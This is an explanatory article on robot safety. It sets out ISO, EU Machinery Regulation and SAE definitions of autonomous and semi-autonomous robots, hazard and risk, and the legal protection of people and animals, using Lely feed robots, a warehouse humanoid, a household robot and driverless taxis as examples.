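# Autonomous and semi-autonomous robots around people and animals: definitions and safety assurance

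## Robots and the basic terms of safety

A robot is a programmed, powered machine that can move itself, handle objects or position things at least partly without a person controlling it. Factories have long kept robots behind fences, but more robots now share barns, warehouses, homes and streets with people and animals. Robot safety is the set of terms, design rules and evidence with which makers, users and regulators try to keep robots from injuring people and animals nearby.

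Both arrangements can exist on a single farm. The Vector, a cattle-feeding system from the Dutch manufacturer Lely, has an overhead crane that loads feed in a closed room and a wheeled robot that mixes the feed and takes it to the cows. Nobody may enter the room while the crane runs, and opening a door without authorisation stops the crane immediately. Lely (2026) warns in the operator manual that the wheeled robot keeps going when this happens. A door switch cannot protect the farmhands and cattle that share an alley with the robot, so their protection has to come from the robot itself, the layout of its route and how people behave around it.

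The usual formal definition of a robot comes from *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the draft of the next edition, keeps that wording, and voting on the draft closed in May 2026. "Actuated" means driven by motors or other power mechanisms. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention, and a robot needs only a degree of it. The definition includes driverless taxis, which few passengers would call robots, but excludes share-trading programs, however independently they run, because they have no mechanism.

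### One cycle in a dairy barn

Cows that put their heads through a fence to eat gradually push their feed out of reach. Lely's Juno is a drum-shaped machine, 1.1 metres across and weighing about 635 kg, that drives along the fence and pushes the feed back. It repeats the same cycle for as long as it drives.

The cycle starts with sensing. Ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to the fence and, according to Lely (2022), work between roughly 0.5 and 2.5 metres. Inductive sensors detect metal strips on the floor, a gyroscope detects turning, and bumper sensors detect contact.

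The control software uses these readings to estimate the robot's position, including its distance from the fence, its angle to the fence, and its distance from the next strip. These estimates can be wrong. The Vector navigates in a similar way, and Lely acknowledges a small chance that a skid or malfunction will make it miss the next wall, fence or strip on its route. If the robot does not detect the expected reference point within a set distance, it stops.

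The Juno's software compares the estimated distance with the distance in the programmed route and calculates a correction. If the bumper has registered a hit, the software stops the machine instead and tries to continue after 30 seconds. To steer, the machine runs one drive wheel faster than the other, using a separate motor for each. Its movement can shift the feed or make a cow pull back her head, which changes the next sensor readings.

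### Why movement changes the problem

Software that only produces text or figures also takes in data and computes a result. What it lacks is momentum. A robot travelling at speed *v* covers a distance of roughly

*d = vt + v²/(2a)*

before it stands still, where *t* is the delay before braking begins and *a* is the deceleration. The current Juno moves at no more than 12 metres a minute, or 0.2 metres per second. Farmers Weekly's *Lely unveils faster, fully autonomous Juno Max feed pusher* gives 72 metres a minute, or 1.2 metres per second, for a successor that is not expected on sale before 2027. Take half a second for *t* and 1 m/s² for *a* (illustrative values, not Lely's). The current machine then needs 12 centimetres to stop and the new one 1.32 metres, eleven times the distance for six times the speed. A bumper reacts only on contact, so all of that distance comes after the first touch.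 This is presumably part of the reason why the faster machine carries a laser scanner and a stereo camera to detect obstacles ahead.

Stopping a robot also does not undo an injury it has already caused, such as a crushed hand, and halting a wheel does not help the foot underneath it. Software can do lasting damage too, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) mentions financial exchanges as a place where autonomous systems act without a physical body. But a person can often check a program's output before acting on it, and an exchange can sometimes cancel a bad trade.

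Lely requires owners to train the Vector's operators and to repeat the training at least once a year, but bystanders, such as a delivery driver who walks into the wrong alley or a visitor's child, don't receive it. Warning signs don't help cows either, but *A robot automating manure cleaning to maintain hygiene in livestock*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA) of a robot that clears manure among cattle, suggests that they can learn what a warning sound means. Bystanders also can't always opt out of being near a robot. A cyclist can't dismiss a robotic taxi in the next lane the way a user can close a chatbot window.

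### Four robots and their surroundings

How much this matters depends heavily on where the machine works and who is near it. The feed pusher has the easiest job of the four machines considered here. It moves slowly along fixed routes over level concrete, with cows on the far side of the fence, but farm workers, vets, children, dogs and cats can all turn up in its path.

A humanoid in a warehouse lifts bins from shelves and carries them along aisles built for people, while order pickers work within reach of its arms. It has a body, a head and limbs, and it moves like a human. Because it walks on two legs, it must constantly keep its balance.

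The household robot rolls through a home on wheels, picks things up with its arms and takes spoken instructions such as "clear the table". A home has no marked routes, and people move the furniture. The robot works around residents, toddlers, guests and pets, and probably none of the people have read its manual.

A driverless taxi is the only one of the four that carries people. It shares public roads with pedestrians, cyclists, human drivers and the occasional dog or deer, and it routinely travels fast enough to kill someone in a collision.

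### Hazard, risk and the means of reducing it

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are near synonyms in everyday English. In French, *risque* can mean either, as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) notes in its vocabulary. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard on safe machine design, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

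The knives in the Vector's mixing bin show the difference between a hazard and a risk. They are a hazard as long as they are sharp. The risk is small while people keep out of the bin, but it rises steeply when someone reaches in to change a blade. Lely therefore leaves that job to its own trained technicians, who must first lock guards over the knives. These precautions make an injury much less likely, although the knives are still a hazard.

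ISO's definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability with severity, so the definition alone does not determine whether a bruise every week is worse than a death every fifty years. The draft uses the concept of tolerable risk, which is the level of risk that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society, with legal requirements as the minimum. "Safe" therefore does not mean free of risk. Some risk remains after every measure, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

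A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Safety functions can be hard to recognise from the outside. Lely's Vector has two features that stop it when something is in the way: a bumper and a set of sensors that detect large obstacles before contact. If the ordinary control system fails to stop the robot in time after the bumper is hit, a separate safety system forces a stop, and a person then has to free the bumper and clear the alarm. Lely states that the obstacle sensors serve only to prevent material damage and are "not intended as a safety system", although to a visitor they would look like better protection than the bumper. They work only on the stretches of route where the farmer has activated them, and the farmer can switch off one side so that the robot ignores cows at the fence. The sensors may sometimes prevent a collision with a person,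 but they should not be relied on to do so.

A safety function is usually designed to bring the robot to a safe state, a condition that the robot can enter and stay in without causing harm. Standing still with the power off is often not a safe state. Turning the Vector's service key cuts power to the motors but does not engage the mechanical brakes. The robot may then roll away on a slope, so Lely permits use of the key only on level ground. A humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto somebody. A taxi that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and a robot arm that freezes while it presses a person against a wall keeps pressing. Each robot therefore needs its own safe state, and some need several, depending on what they are doing when the problem starts.

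The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and kinds of encounter for which a robot is designed and assured. The Vector's manual defines much of its domain in numbers. Air temperature must be between −20 and 40 °C. Slopes may not exceed 8% in the direction of travel or 2.5% across it, and at full speed the robot can take bumps of up to 10 millimetres. The bin may hold up to 800 kg, because a heavier load lengthens the braking distance. The route may not cross a public road. ISO's related term, "normal operating conditions", covers things like humidity and unstable electrical supply. Encounters are harder to specify. Lely deals with children mostly by telling the farmer to keep them off the track, which formally excludes them from the domain but doesn't settle what happens if a child wanders onto the track.

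### When a robot meets its specification and still hurts someone

Verification confirms, by examination and objective evidence, that a robot meets its requirements. Validation uses the same kind of evidence to confirm that the robot meets the requirements of a specific intended use, which in practice means checking whether engineers wrote the right requirements.

Lely, for example, specifies that the Juno's bumper stops the machine when it hits an object at least 60 centimetres above the floor. A technician could verify this by striking the bumper at that height two hundred times and recording two hundred stops. To validate it, someone has to go into barns and find out what is present below that height.

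Developers do not always distinguish verification from validation in the same way. The maker of the manure robot in the EU-OSHA case study tests it first in clean barns without fodder or manure, then on 30 to 40 working test farms, and counts all of this as verification. The company considers validation to begin with commercial users. Under ISO's definitions, the trials on test farms already include a good deal of validation, since they show whether the machine suits a real barn.

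The same robot shows how much safety can depend on a single requirement. Its bumper stops it at obstacles of 15 kg or more. The developers had to set this threshold high enough for the robot to move manure efficiently but low enough for it to be safe. If the figure means what it appears to mean, a farm cat would not trigger a stop, even if the bumper passed every test at 15 kg.

ISO defines reliability as the ability of a machine or its parts to perform a required function under specified conditions, for a given period, without failing. A robot can be reliable in this sense and still be dangerous. Suppose a farmhand slips in the feed alley and is knocked unconscious, and the Juno comes along on schedule. Its sensors all work and its software has no bugs. Its bumper would stop it for anything 60 centimetres high, but the farmhand is lying lower than that, so the 635 kg robot may keep pushing.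 It would be doing what its specification requires, and its fault log would be empty.

A robot can also be unreliable without being very dangerous. A feed pusher that breaks down twice a week and stops in the alley poses little danger on level ground. Still, reliability and safety overlap. A safety function is worthless unless it is reliable, and ISO lists reliable equipment among the ways to limit people's exposure to hazards, plausibly because people seldom need to reach into a machine that seldom jams. But a maker's record of ten years without a breakdown is evidence of reliability and doesn't prove that the machine is safe.

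Designers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO defines as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a child might try to sit on a slow, flat-topped machine such as the Juno, which carries a sticker forbidding this. Validation has to determine whether the sticker is enough.

Safety is easier to assure when engineers have programmed a robot's behaviour explicitly. Programmers gave the Juno its rule for a bumper hit, and another engineer can read that rule, trace what triggers it and test it at its limits. For learned behaviour, developers show a model many examples, often labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs fit. The model then has to deal with scenes that were not among the examples. No line of code in such a model defines what counts as a person,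 so engineers cannot check the definition by reading it, and a toddler in a cow costume may or may not resemble anything in the training data. Some systems also keep learning after delivery, so the robot in use gradually becomes different from the one that was tested. Lloyd's Register Foundation pointed out in 2016 that learning can extend to the logic by which a robot chooses its next action, and that someone would have to assure the result to some level of acceptable risk.

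Anyone who wants to use these robots around people or animals therefore faces several questions. How much must a machine do by itself before it counts as autonomous, and what are the legal consequences if it does? Whose injuries count, and are animals included? How fast may a robot move near a person, and how hard may it touch one? Can a separate monitor catch the robot's mistakes in time, including those of a model that nobody can read line by line? Can a human supervisor do so, perhaps while watching a dozen robots? How much can we learn from accident records about machines that have not been in use for long? What should a regulator require of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting?

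## What makes a robot autonomous or semi-autonomous

No single threshold makes a robot autonomous, because standards bodies and lawmakers use the word to settle different questions. An engineer may need to know whether a person is steering right now. A safety inspector cares more about whether the robot still stops for a child when nobody is watching it, and a traffic lawyer wants to know who counts as the driver. The same robot can be autonomous for the engineer's purposes but not for the inspector's. Ertle (2013) pointed out in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* that the meaning of "autonomy" also varies between research fields.

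### ISO's definition and its four modes

Two phrases in ISO's definition of autonomy limit what the word covers. "Intended tasks" ties the ability to a particular job. The Juno can push feed back to the fence by itself, so it is autonomous at that job even though it can't milk a cow. "Current state and sensing" rules out a clockwork toy, which makes the same movements whether or not there is a wall in front of it. The definition doesn't require a robot to choose its own goals. The farmer decides when and where the Juno drives, and the Juno only has to carry out that decision without help.

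A robot can have this ability without using it at a given moment. In its draft vocabulary of December 2025, ISO therefore also defines operating modes, which describe how and how far an operator intervenes in the control of the robot:

- In manual mode, an operator controls the robot directly.
- In automatic mode, the robot executes programmed tasks.
- In semi-autonomous mode, the robot's program and simultaneous inputs from a person together determine its motion.
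- In autonomous mode, the robot accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention.

Automatic and autonomous modes can overlap. A welding arm that repeats one path behind a fence is clearly in automatic mode. The Juno on its round fits both descriptions because it follows a programmed route without human intervention. Autonomous mode doesn't require movement, and ISO's example is a service robot waiting for a command.

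A robot is in semi-autonomous mode only when a person and a program act at the same time to control it. If a worker steers a warehouse humanoid by joystick all morning and leaves it to work alone all afternoon, it switches from manual to autonomous mode and is never in semi-autonomous mode. It would be in semi-autonomous mode if the worker pushed the joystick forward while the program placed the robot's feet and kept it balanced.

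According to ISO, in this mode a person may override the program, for example to steer, and the program may override the person, for example to avoid a collision. Suppose the humanoid is walking down an aisle under its program and a worker steers it around a puddle of oil that its cameras have missed. This correction works only if the worker is paying attention. If the worker is steering and an order picker steps out from behind a shelf, the program can halt the humanoid, but only if its sensors detect the order picker.

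The label "semi-autonomous" therefore doesn't specify which command takes priority when two conflict, which a safety engineer needs to know. Even a simple rule that gives the program priority in avoiding collisions and the worker priority in everything else can cause problems. If the humanoid is blocking a doorway during a fire, the worker may want to drive it out of the way while the program keeps it still because the people trying to escape are too close. The draft also uses the term "single point of control" for an arrangement in which only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. This matters to anyone who reaches into a stuck robot, because a colleague at a screen might otherwise set it moving.

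The text is a draft, so its wording may change. ISO's 2021 edition described the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's operation. The draft slightly broadens this role to include changing parameters and programs, so a farmer who edits the Juno's route would be acting as its operator.

Elsewhere, ISO uses "semi-autonomous" differently. *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO, 2024), a safety standard for automated farm machinery, applies the word to machine functions that run without an operator for part of the operating cycle and under an operator's control for the rest. The operating cycle is the complete set of tasks in an operation, such as cultivating a field. A farm machine with the humanoid's morning and afternoon routine would therefore qualify. In a standard for mining and earth-moving equipment, ISO (2019) refers to "semi-autonomous machines",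 applying the word to the whole machine. A buyer who reads "semi-autonomous" in a brochure can't tell which of these meanings the seller intends.

### Why a purely teleoperated arm is not a robot

A mechanical arm in a contaminated laboratory copies the hand movements of a technician in the next room. It has motors, joints and quite possibly a lot of software, but it lacks the degree of autonomy that the definition of a robot requires, because the technician supplies every movement. ISO gives "teleoperated remote manipulator" and unpowered exoskeleton as examples of a robotic device, which is a mechanism developed with robotic technology that lacks some characteristic of a robot.

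The same vocabulary defines teleoperation as the real-time control of a *robot's* motion by a person at a remote site, with bomb disposal and surgery among the examples. The likely explanation for this apparent contradiction is that teleoperation describes how people use a machine, and a machine that can also act by itself remains a robot while they control it. ISO notes that a mobile robot may have a remote control in addition to its autonomous operation. The laboratory arm, by contrast, can only follow the technician's hand.

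The boundary is easy to cross, however, because ISO sets no minimum degree of autonomy. If an engineer gives a teleoperated arm a force sensor and a routine that pulls it back when it meets too much resistance, it has arguably become a robot. The label is also a poor guide to danger, since a teleoperated arm can break a wrist as easily as a robot can.

### Who keeps the machine safe

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode that ensures all of its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator" throughout the area where it travels and works.

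This definition does not depend on how capable the machine is or who plans its work. The warehouse humanoid could ask a worker to approve every bin before lifting it and still qualify, as long as it protects people in the aisles without the worker's constant attention. A machine that planned its entire day but needed someone to walk beside it with a stop button would not qualify, because that person would constantly be providing a safety function. The word "permanent" allows occasional human involvement, including by a remote supervisor with limited powers. Even when a supervisor gives an order, the machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself.

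Machinery classed as autonomous mobile machinery must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles where these could create a risk. Some machines need both, depending on the risk assessment. A steering failure must not affect the machine's safety. The manufacturer must describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones in the instructions.

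European Union law relies on a driver for the safety of remote-controlled machinery, whereas for autonomous machinery it relies on the machine's own protection. It counts a person guiding a machine by remote control as the driver, and it requires the machine to stop automatically if, for example, the driver loses control or no valid signal arrives within a set time. The law's definitions for mobile machinery include no semi-autonomous class. They depend on whether a machine *has* an autonomous mode, so the humanoid would remain autonomous mobile machinery even while a technician drove it by hand.

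### Who does the driving

The best-known scheme for road vehicles is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an engineering association, developed jointly with ISO. It classifies driving automation by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback.

The driving task is everything a driver does in real time in traffic, such as steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination isn't part of it. The fallback is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves its operating domain: either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop. SAE International combines these roles into six levels:

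| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

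A taxi that drives itself around one city and can bring itself to a safe stop is at Level 4. Even if it never made a mistake, it would not be at Level 5, which requires a vehicle to drive itself wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

These levels apply to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so the same car may be at Level 0 on a country lane, Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 4 while it parks itself. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing a Safe Vehicle Autonomy Future* (2024) warns that drivers need to know when the level changes, because their duties change with it.

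SAE International's levels of driving automation also express what the manufacturer intends. SAE considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level. If the user of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the feature is still at Level 3 and the user is still officially the person ready to take over. Likewise, a prototype being developed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it on the road.

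A system with a lower level of automation can be a greater achievement than one with a higher level. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep other traffic out of their way. A Level 3 feature that has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

The same event can be classified differently under the driving levels and ISO's modes. Suppose a dog runs into the road, the driver doesn't react, and the car brakes by itself. If ISO's vocabulary applied to this car, the car would seem to be briefly in semi-autonomous mode, with the program overruling the person to avoid a collision. But SAE International puts automatic emergency braking at Level 0, because it doesn't take over any of the driving on a sustained basis.

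SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous". It argues that a vehicle that depends on outside communication for important functions should be called cooperative rather than autonomous. It also argues that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its users' commands. ISO has issued one document that defines autonomy and another that discourages the term.

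### Who selects the target

The US Defense Department uses a different distinction, based on who selects the target. Under the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A missile can therefore steer itself, track a moving target and home in on it, and still be semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target.

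The department classifies a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even when an operator watches it and can override it. It calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous system.

The directive doesn't apply to civilian robots, but it shows that a definition can single out one decision because of its moral weight. For example, a household robot that takes out the rubbish may move its arm in exactly the same way whether it throws away the papers a resident points to or whatever it classifies as rubbish. ISO's modes don't distinguish well between these cases, because the difference is who chose the papers.

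### Mode, degree and level

Much of the confusion about autonomy comes from treating modes, degrees and levels as the same thing. A mode describes how a person and a program share control at a given time, and it can change as soon as somebody picks up a joystick. A degree describes how much a robot can do without help. ISO suggests assessing the degree for a particular application, based on how good the robot's decisions are and how independent it is of people. A level is a class in a scheme such as SAE International's, and the manufacturer assigns it based on the design.

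A humanoid robot in manual mode has the same degree of autonomy as it had an hour earlier, when it was working alone. An airport shuttle has a high level of driving automation but makes few difficult decisions. The term "semi-autonomous" is especially misleading because it sounds like a degree of about one half. ISO uses the term for a mode in its vocabulary, and states in its farm machinery standard that it is "not a level or a category of a machine".

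SAE International rejects fractional levels such as "2.5" because they would blur the division of roles the levels are meant to clarify. The World Economic Forum nevertheless lists "L2+" in its chart of driving modes.

If an advertisement calls a household robot "90% autonomous", the figure might mean that the robot spends 90% of its working time in autonomous mode, or that it can finish 90% of the chores on some list. A parent could learn little about safety from either figure if the remaining 10% includes every encounter with a toddler.

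### One scale or four

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. For a humanoid robot choosing which bin to lift, the levels work roughly as follows. At level 1 the worker chooses alone. From level 2 the computer offers options, and by level 4 it selects one that the worker is free to ignore. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the worker approves, and at level 6 it announces the choice early enough for the worker to stop it. At level 7 it acts and then must report what it did. Above level 7 the worker is less and less entitled to a report, and at level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

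The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters in practice because, if the worker is away, a level 6 humanoid lifts the bin while a level 5 humanoid leaves it on the shelf.

This scale mainly concerns choosing and carrying out actions, which are only part of what a robot does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a level of automation for each function instead of a single overall level.

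The Juno senses its surroundings, estimates its position and turns its wheels without help, but it decides very little because the farmer has already programmed the route. A household robot might instead photograph an unfamiliar object, ask a resident what it is, choose where to put it and carry it there. It would depend on a person for the analysis, but not for the choice or the movement. A single score for overall autonomy might be the same for both robots and would not show where each relies on people.

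The profile also helps a designer decide what to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed considering first the effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. For air traffic control, they favoured extensive automation to gather and analyse information, but thought that in high-risk decisions the computer should at most suggest an option. This reasoning applies reasonably well to robots, but not completely. An air traffic controller usually has time to consider a suggestion, but a taxi that waited for a person's approval before braking would hit the cyclist.

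### Do levels hide the work people do?

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2013) make a more fundamental objection to level scales. They argue that autonomy combines at least two things: self-sufficiency, the capability to get along without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot can have one without the other. An owner may forbid a highly capable household robot to do anything without permission but let a clumsy one act freely, and it isn't obvious which should rank higher on a scale of autonomy.

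Their other main complaint is that levels encourage designers to assign each part of a job to either the person or the machine, when much of the work is joint. A humanoid and an order picker who share an aisle have to anticipate each other's movements, signal their intentions and recover from each other's mistakes, and a scale that records only who does what leaves this out. Automation also creates new work for people, who have to watch the humanoid, free it when it gets stuck and notice when it has misunderstood its task. Moving up a level may therefore change people's work without reducing it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, had already recommended in 2012 that the department abandon levels of autonomy.

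The usual reply is that regulators need thresholds, because a law either applies to a machine or doesn't, and a police officer can't charge someone on the basis of a four-part profile. One stated purpose of SAE International's driving levels is to settle the scope of laws and regulations, and some US states have used "autonomous" in legislation for roughly Level 3 and above. The driving levels also avoid part of the criticism, because they don't rank systems by merit and they specify what the person has to do at every level. However, they don't capture whether a real person can do it, as the sleeping Level 3 user shows.

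The reply seems right about thresholds, but it doesn't show that regulators need a scale. The European Union's definition of autonomous mobile machinery uses a threshold without levels, based on whether the machine ensures its own safety functions or depends on an operator to do so. That single question is easier to apply to a feed pusher than six levels designed for cars. ISO deliberately left the six driving levels out of its farm machinery standard. It explains that farm machines and their functions vary too much for anyone to specify accurately how to reduce their risks from the type and mode of their functions alone.

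Autonomy levels work best when the machines are similar and the human's role is clear, as with cars and drivers. Even then, regulators need to check separately that people can perform the role a level assigns them.

### The four robots classified

The weapons directive's definition covers none of the four robots, and each of the other definitions covers only some of them. In the table, each robot is assumed to be doing its ordinary work.

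| Robot | Mode in the ISO draft vocabulary | European Union machinery law | SAE International level | ISO farm machinery term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed pusher on its round | Autonomous, and arguably also automatic | Autonomous mobile machinery, if it ensures its safety functions without constant help | Does not apply | Autonomous, or semi-autonomous if a farmer drives it for part of the work |
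| Warehouse humanoid | Autonomous when working alone, semi-autonomous when a worker steers and the program keeps its balance | Autonomous mobile machinery, on the same condition | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Household robot | Autonomous once it has its instruction | Probably outside the law, as a household appliance | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Driverless taxi | Autonomous | Outside the law, as a motor vehicle | Level 4, if it performs its own fallback | Does not apply |

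All four robots are autonomous in the vocabulary's sense while they work alone, so the word does little to distinguish a slow drum in a barn from a car in city traffic. The more specific definitions are more informative, but no two of the robots fall under the same set. The household robot has the least predictable surroundings, and only the general vocabulary clearly covers it.

### A household robot that calls for help

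The definitions are hardest to apply when control passes back and forth between the robot and a person. Suppose a resident asks a household robot to clear the table. The robot takes away the plates and picks up a pan of hot soup, but then a chair blocks its way. It calls for help, and a worker in another city connects to its cameras. Whether the robot counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous then depends on what the worker does.

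The worker might only give advice, such as "go round the left side of the table", and leave the movement to the robot. This isn't semi-autonomous mode, because the worker isn't steering while the program runs. The robot is still in autonomous mode if advice doesn't count as "direct human intervention", but ISO doesn't specify whether it does. For cars, SAE International says that a driving system keeps its automation level when a remote assistant, looking through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an object on the road as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed, because the system is still doing all the driving. ISO's farm machinery standard suggests the opposite, since it counts information that helps a machine handle an exception as operator interaction.

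Alternatively, the worker might steer the robot while its program prevents it from bumping into the chair or tilting the pan, which is semi-autonomous mode. If the worker controls every movement, the robot is in manual mode and the worker is teleoperating it. It is still a robot, because it can clear plates by itself. But if a company sold a machine whose remote workers did everything, it would be a robotic device under ISO's vocabulary, even if it were advertised as a robot. A machine that worked unaided for five minutes a day would presumably count as a robot, because there is no minimum amount of unaided work.

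The machinery law probably doesn't cover this robot at home, but it might if a hotel used the same model in its restaurant. The law allows a remote supervisor to give only limited orders, and steering the robot goes beyond them. The worker would probably count as a driver, and the robot would have to stop by itself if the connection failed.

For safety, the most useful idea to borrow from SAE International is fallback, which covers what happens when a system can't carry on as normal. Suppose a robot that clears tables is carrying a pan of soup when it needs a worker's help. One design puts the pan down on a stable surface and folds in its arms before calling the worker. It reaches a safe state without a person, much like a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and waits for a remote driver to bring it home. Another design stands still, holding the pan out over the edge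 of the table until somebody takes over. That is closer to Level 3, where a person has to be ready to respond and the system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. The maker could call both robots autonomous, since both can clear plates without help. But if the worker takes five minutes to answer and a toddler wanders in, the second robot will still be holding the soup over the edge of the table.

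## Who is to be protected: people, farm animals, pets and wildlife

A toddler who walks under the hot soup a robot is carrying has the same claim to protection as the adult who asked the robot to clear the table. A pet dog has a weaker claim, and a mouse behind the skirting board has practically none. This ranking comes partly from law, and the law's exact wording affects which sensors a manufacturer has to fit.

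### How the Machinery Regulation ranks them

Article 1 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation aims at a high level of protection for the health and safety of persons and, "where appropriate", of domestic animals and property, as well as for the environment "where applicable". The regulation doesn't specify when protecting animals is appropriate. Presumably it is appropriate when a machine works among animals, as a feed pusher does, but not when it stamps metal in a factory.

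The definitions in Annex III are narrower. A danger zone is a zone in or around a machine where a person is subject to a risk, and an exposed person is anyone wholly or partly inside it. A pen that no human can enter is therefore not a danger zone, even if a robot's arm sweeps through it while calves are inside. The start-up requirements also cover only people. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves exposed persons time to leave or to prevent the start. A "safety component" is likewise a part whose failure endangers persons, so a sensor sold only to keep robots off cows' feet would not qualify.

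The European Commission must also focus mainly on people when it decides which types of machine need special approval procedures. Its criteria include how severely a person would be harmed and how many people would be affected, but there are no equivalent criteria for animals.

Domestic animals get more protection under section 3.3.3, which requires autonomous mobile machinery to have an enclosed zone, detection devices or both. The devices must be intended to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" that could endanger people or domestic animals, or stop the machine from working safely. Domestic animals therefore count as something that can be harmed, unlike inanimate obstacles.

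An enclosed zone does little to protect a cow that lives inside it. A fence with door switches would keep visitors out of the barn but leave the herd in with the robot. Detection seems necessary in any careful risk assessment of a feed alley. It is unclear from the text whether a bumper that reacts only on contact detects a cow "in its vicinity".

The regulation gives a farm dog the same protection as a cow. But it excludes motor vehicles and many household appliances, so it gives a dog more protection from a feed pusher than from a household robot. It also does not define "domestic animal", so it is unclear whether it covers farmed deer and feral cats.

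A wild hare is at most an "other obstacle", so the maker has to provide for detecting it only if it could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine. Hitting a red deer might create such a danger, but running over a hare almost certainly wouldn't. The regulation's essential environmental requirements don't protect hares either, because they apply only to machines that spread pesticides.

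One sentence goes further, perhaps by accident. It forbids machines with trailers or towed equipment to create risks for persons, domestic animals or "any other obstacle" in the danger zone. Taken literally, "any other obstacle" includes wild animals such as hares, as well as objects such as bollards. They are protected only in places where a person would also be at risk, because that is what makes a place a danger zone.

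### Safeguards that assume an adult worker

The regulation protects every person in a danger zone, including children and people who should not be there. But many practical safeguards work only for someone who is standing up, understands the machine and can get out of the way.

Size and posture are the most obvious problems. The Juno's bumper works from 60 centimetres above the floor, which is too high for a crawling baby or a sleeping dog. The manure robot that stops for obstacles of 15 kg or more might not stop for a one-year-old, who typically weighs about 10 kg. The same contact can also be worse for a small body, because a robot edge that hits an adult's thigh may hit a child's head. Engineers have to allow for this when they set limits for contact with human bodies.

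Children and animals also change direction, or fall, with little warning. In late August 2026, a two-year-old crossing a San Francisco street with her father fell as a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, approached. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*, reports the father's account that the car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her, and Waymo's reply that it would not have hit her. They may both be right, since a four-metre gap is comfortable if the car had been slowing gently but alarming if it had braked as hard as it could. In either case, a child who falls suddenly has a different shape and path from those the software was predicting a moment earlier.

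People need knowledge, as well as strength and reach, to use warnings and stop buttons. The Machinery Regulation generally requires emergency stop devices that people can see clearly and reach quickly, but babies and cows can't use them, and a visitor may not know what they do. Even a competent adult on the pavement has few ways to stop a driverless taxi. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) reports that Waymo's passengers can tap a button to get human support, while people outside are officially meant to scan a code on the car that leads to a web page with contact details. Scanning a code is little help to someone who urgently needs the car to stay still.

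### Injury is only part of an animal's welfare

A robot can make a cow's life worse without touching her, for example by frightening her away from her feed. *A Step Too Far?* (Travers, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) notes that the food industry increasingly assesses such effects with the Five Domains model. Four of the domains are nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions. The fifth is the animal's mental state, meaning the fear, pain, frustration, comfort or pleasure that results from the other four.

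A feed pusher affects all five aspects of a cow's welfare. It improves nutrition by keeping feed within reach, but it adds noise to the barn. If it makes a timid cow give up her place at the fence, it alters her behaviour and may leave her frightened or frustrated. It could also injure a cow's foot, which is probably the only one of these effects that would appear in an accident report.

The Machinery Regulation addresses mental harm to people but not to animals. It requires manufacturers to adapt their precautions against psychological stress to how humans and machines share a space or interact.

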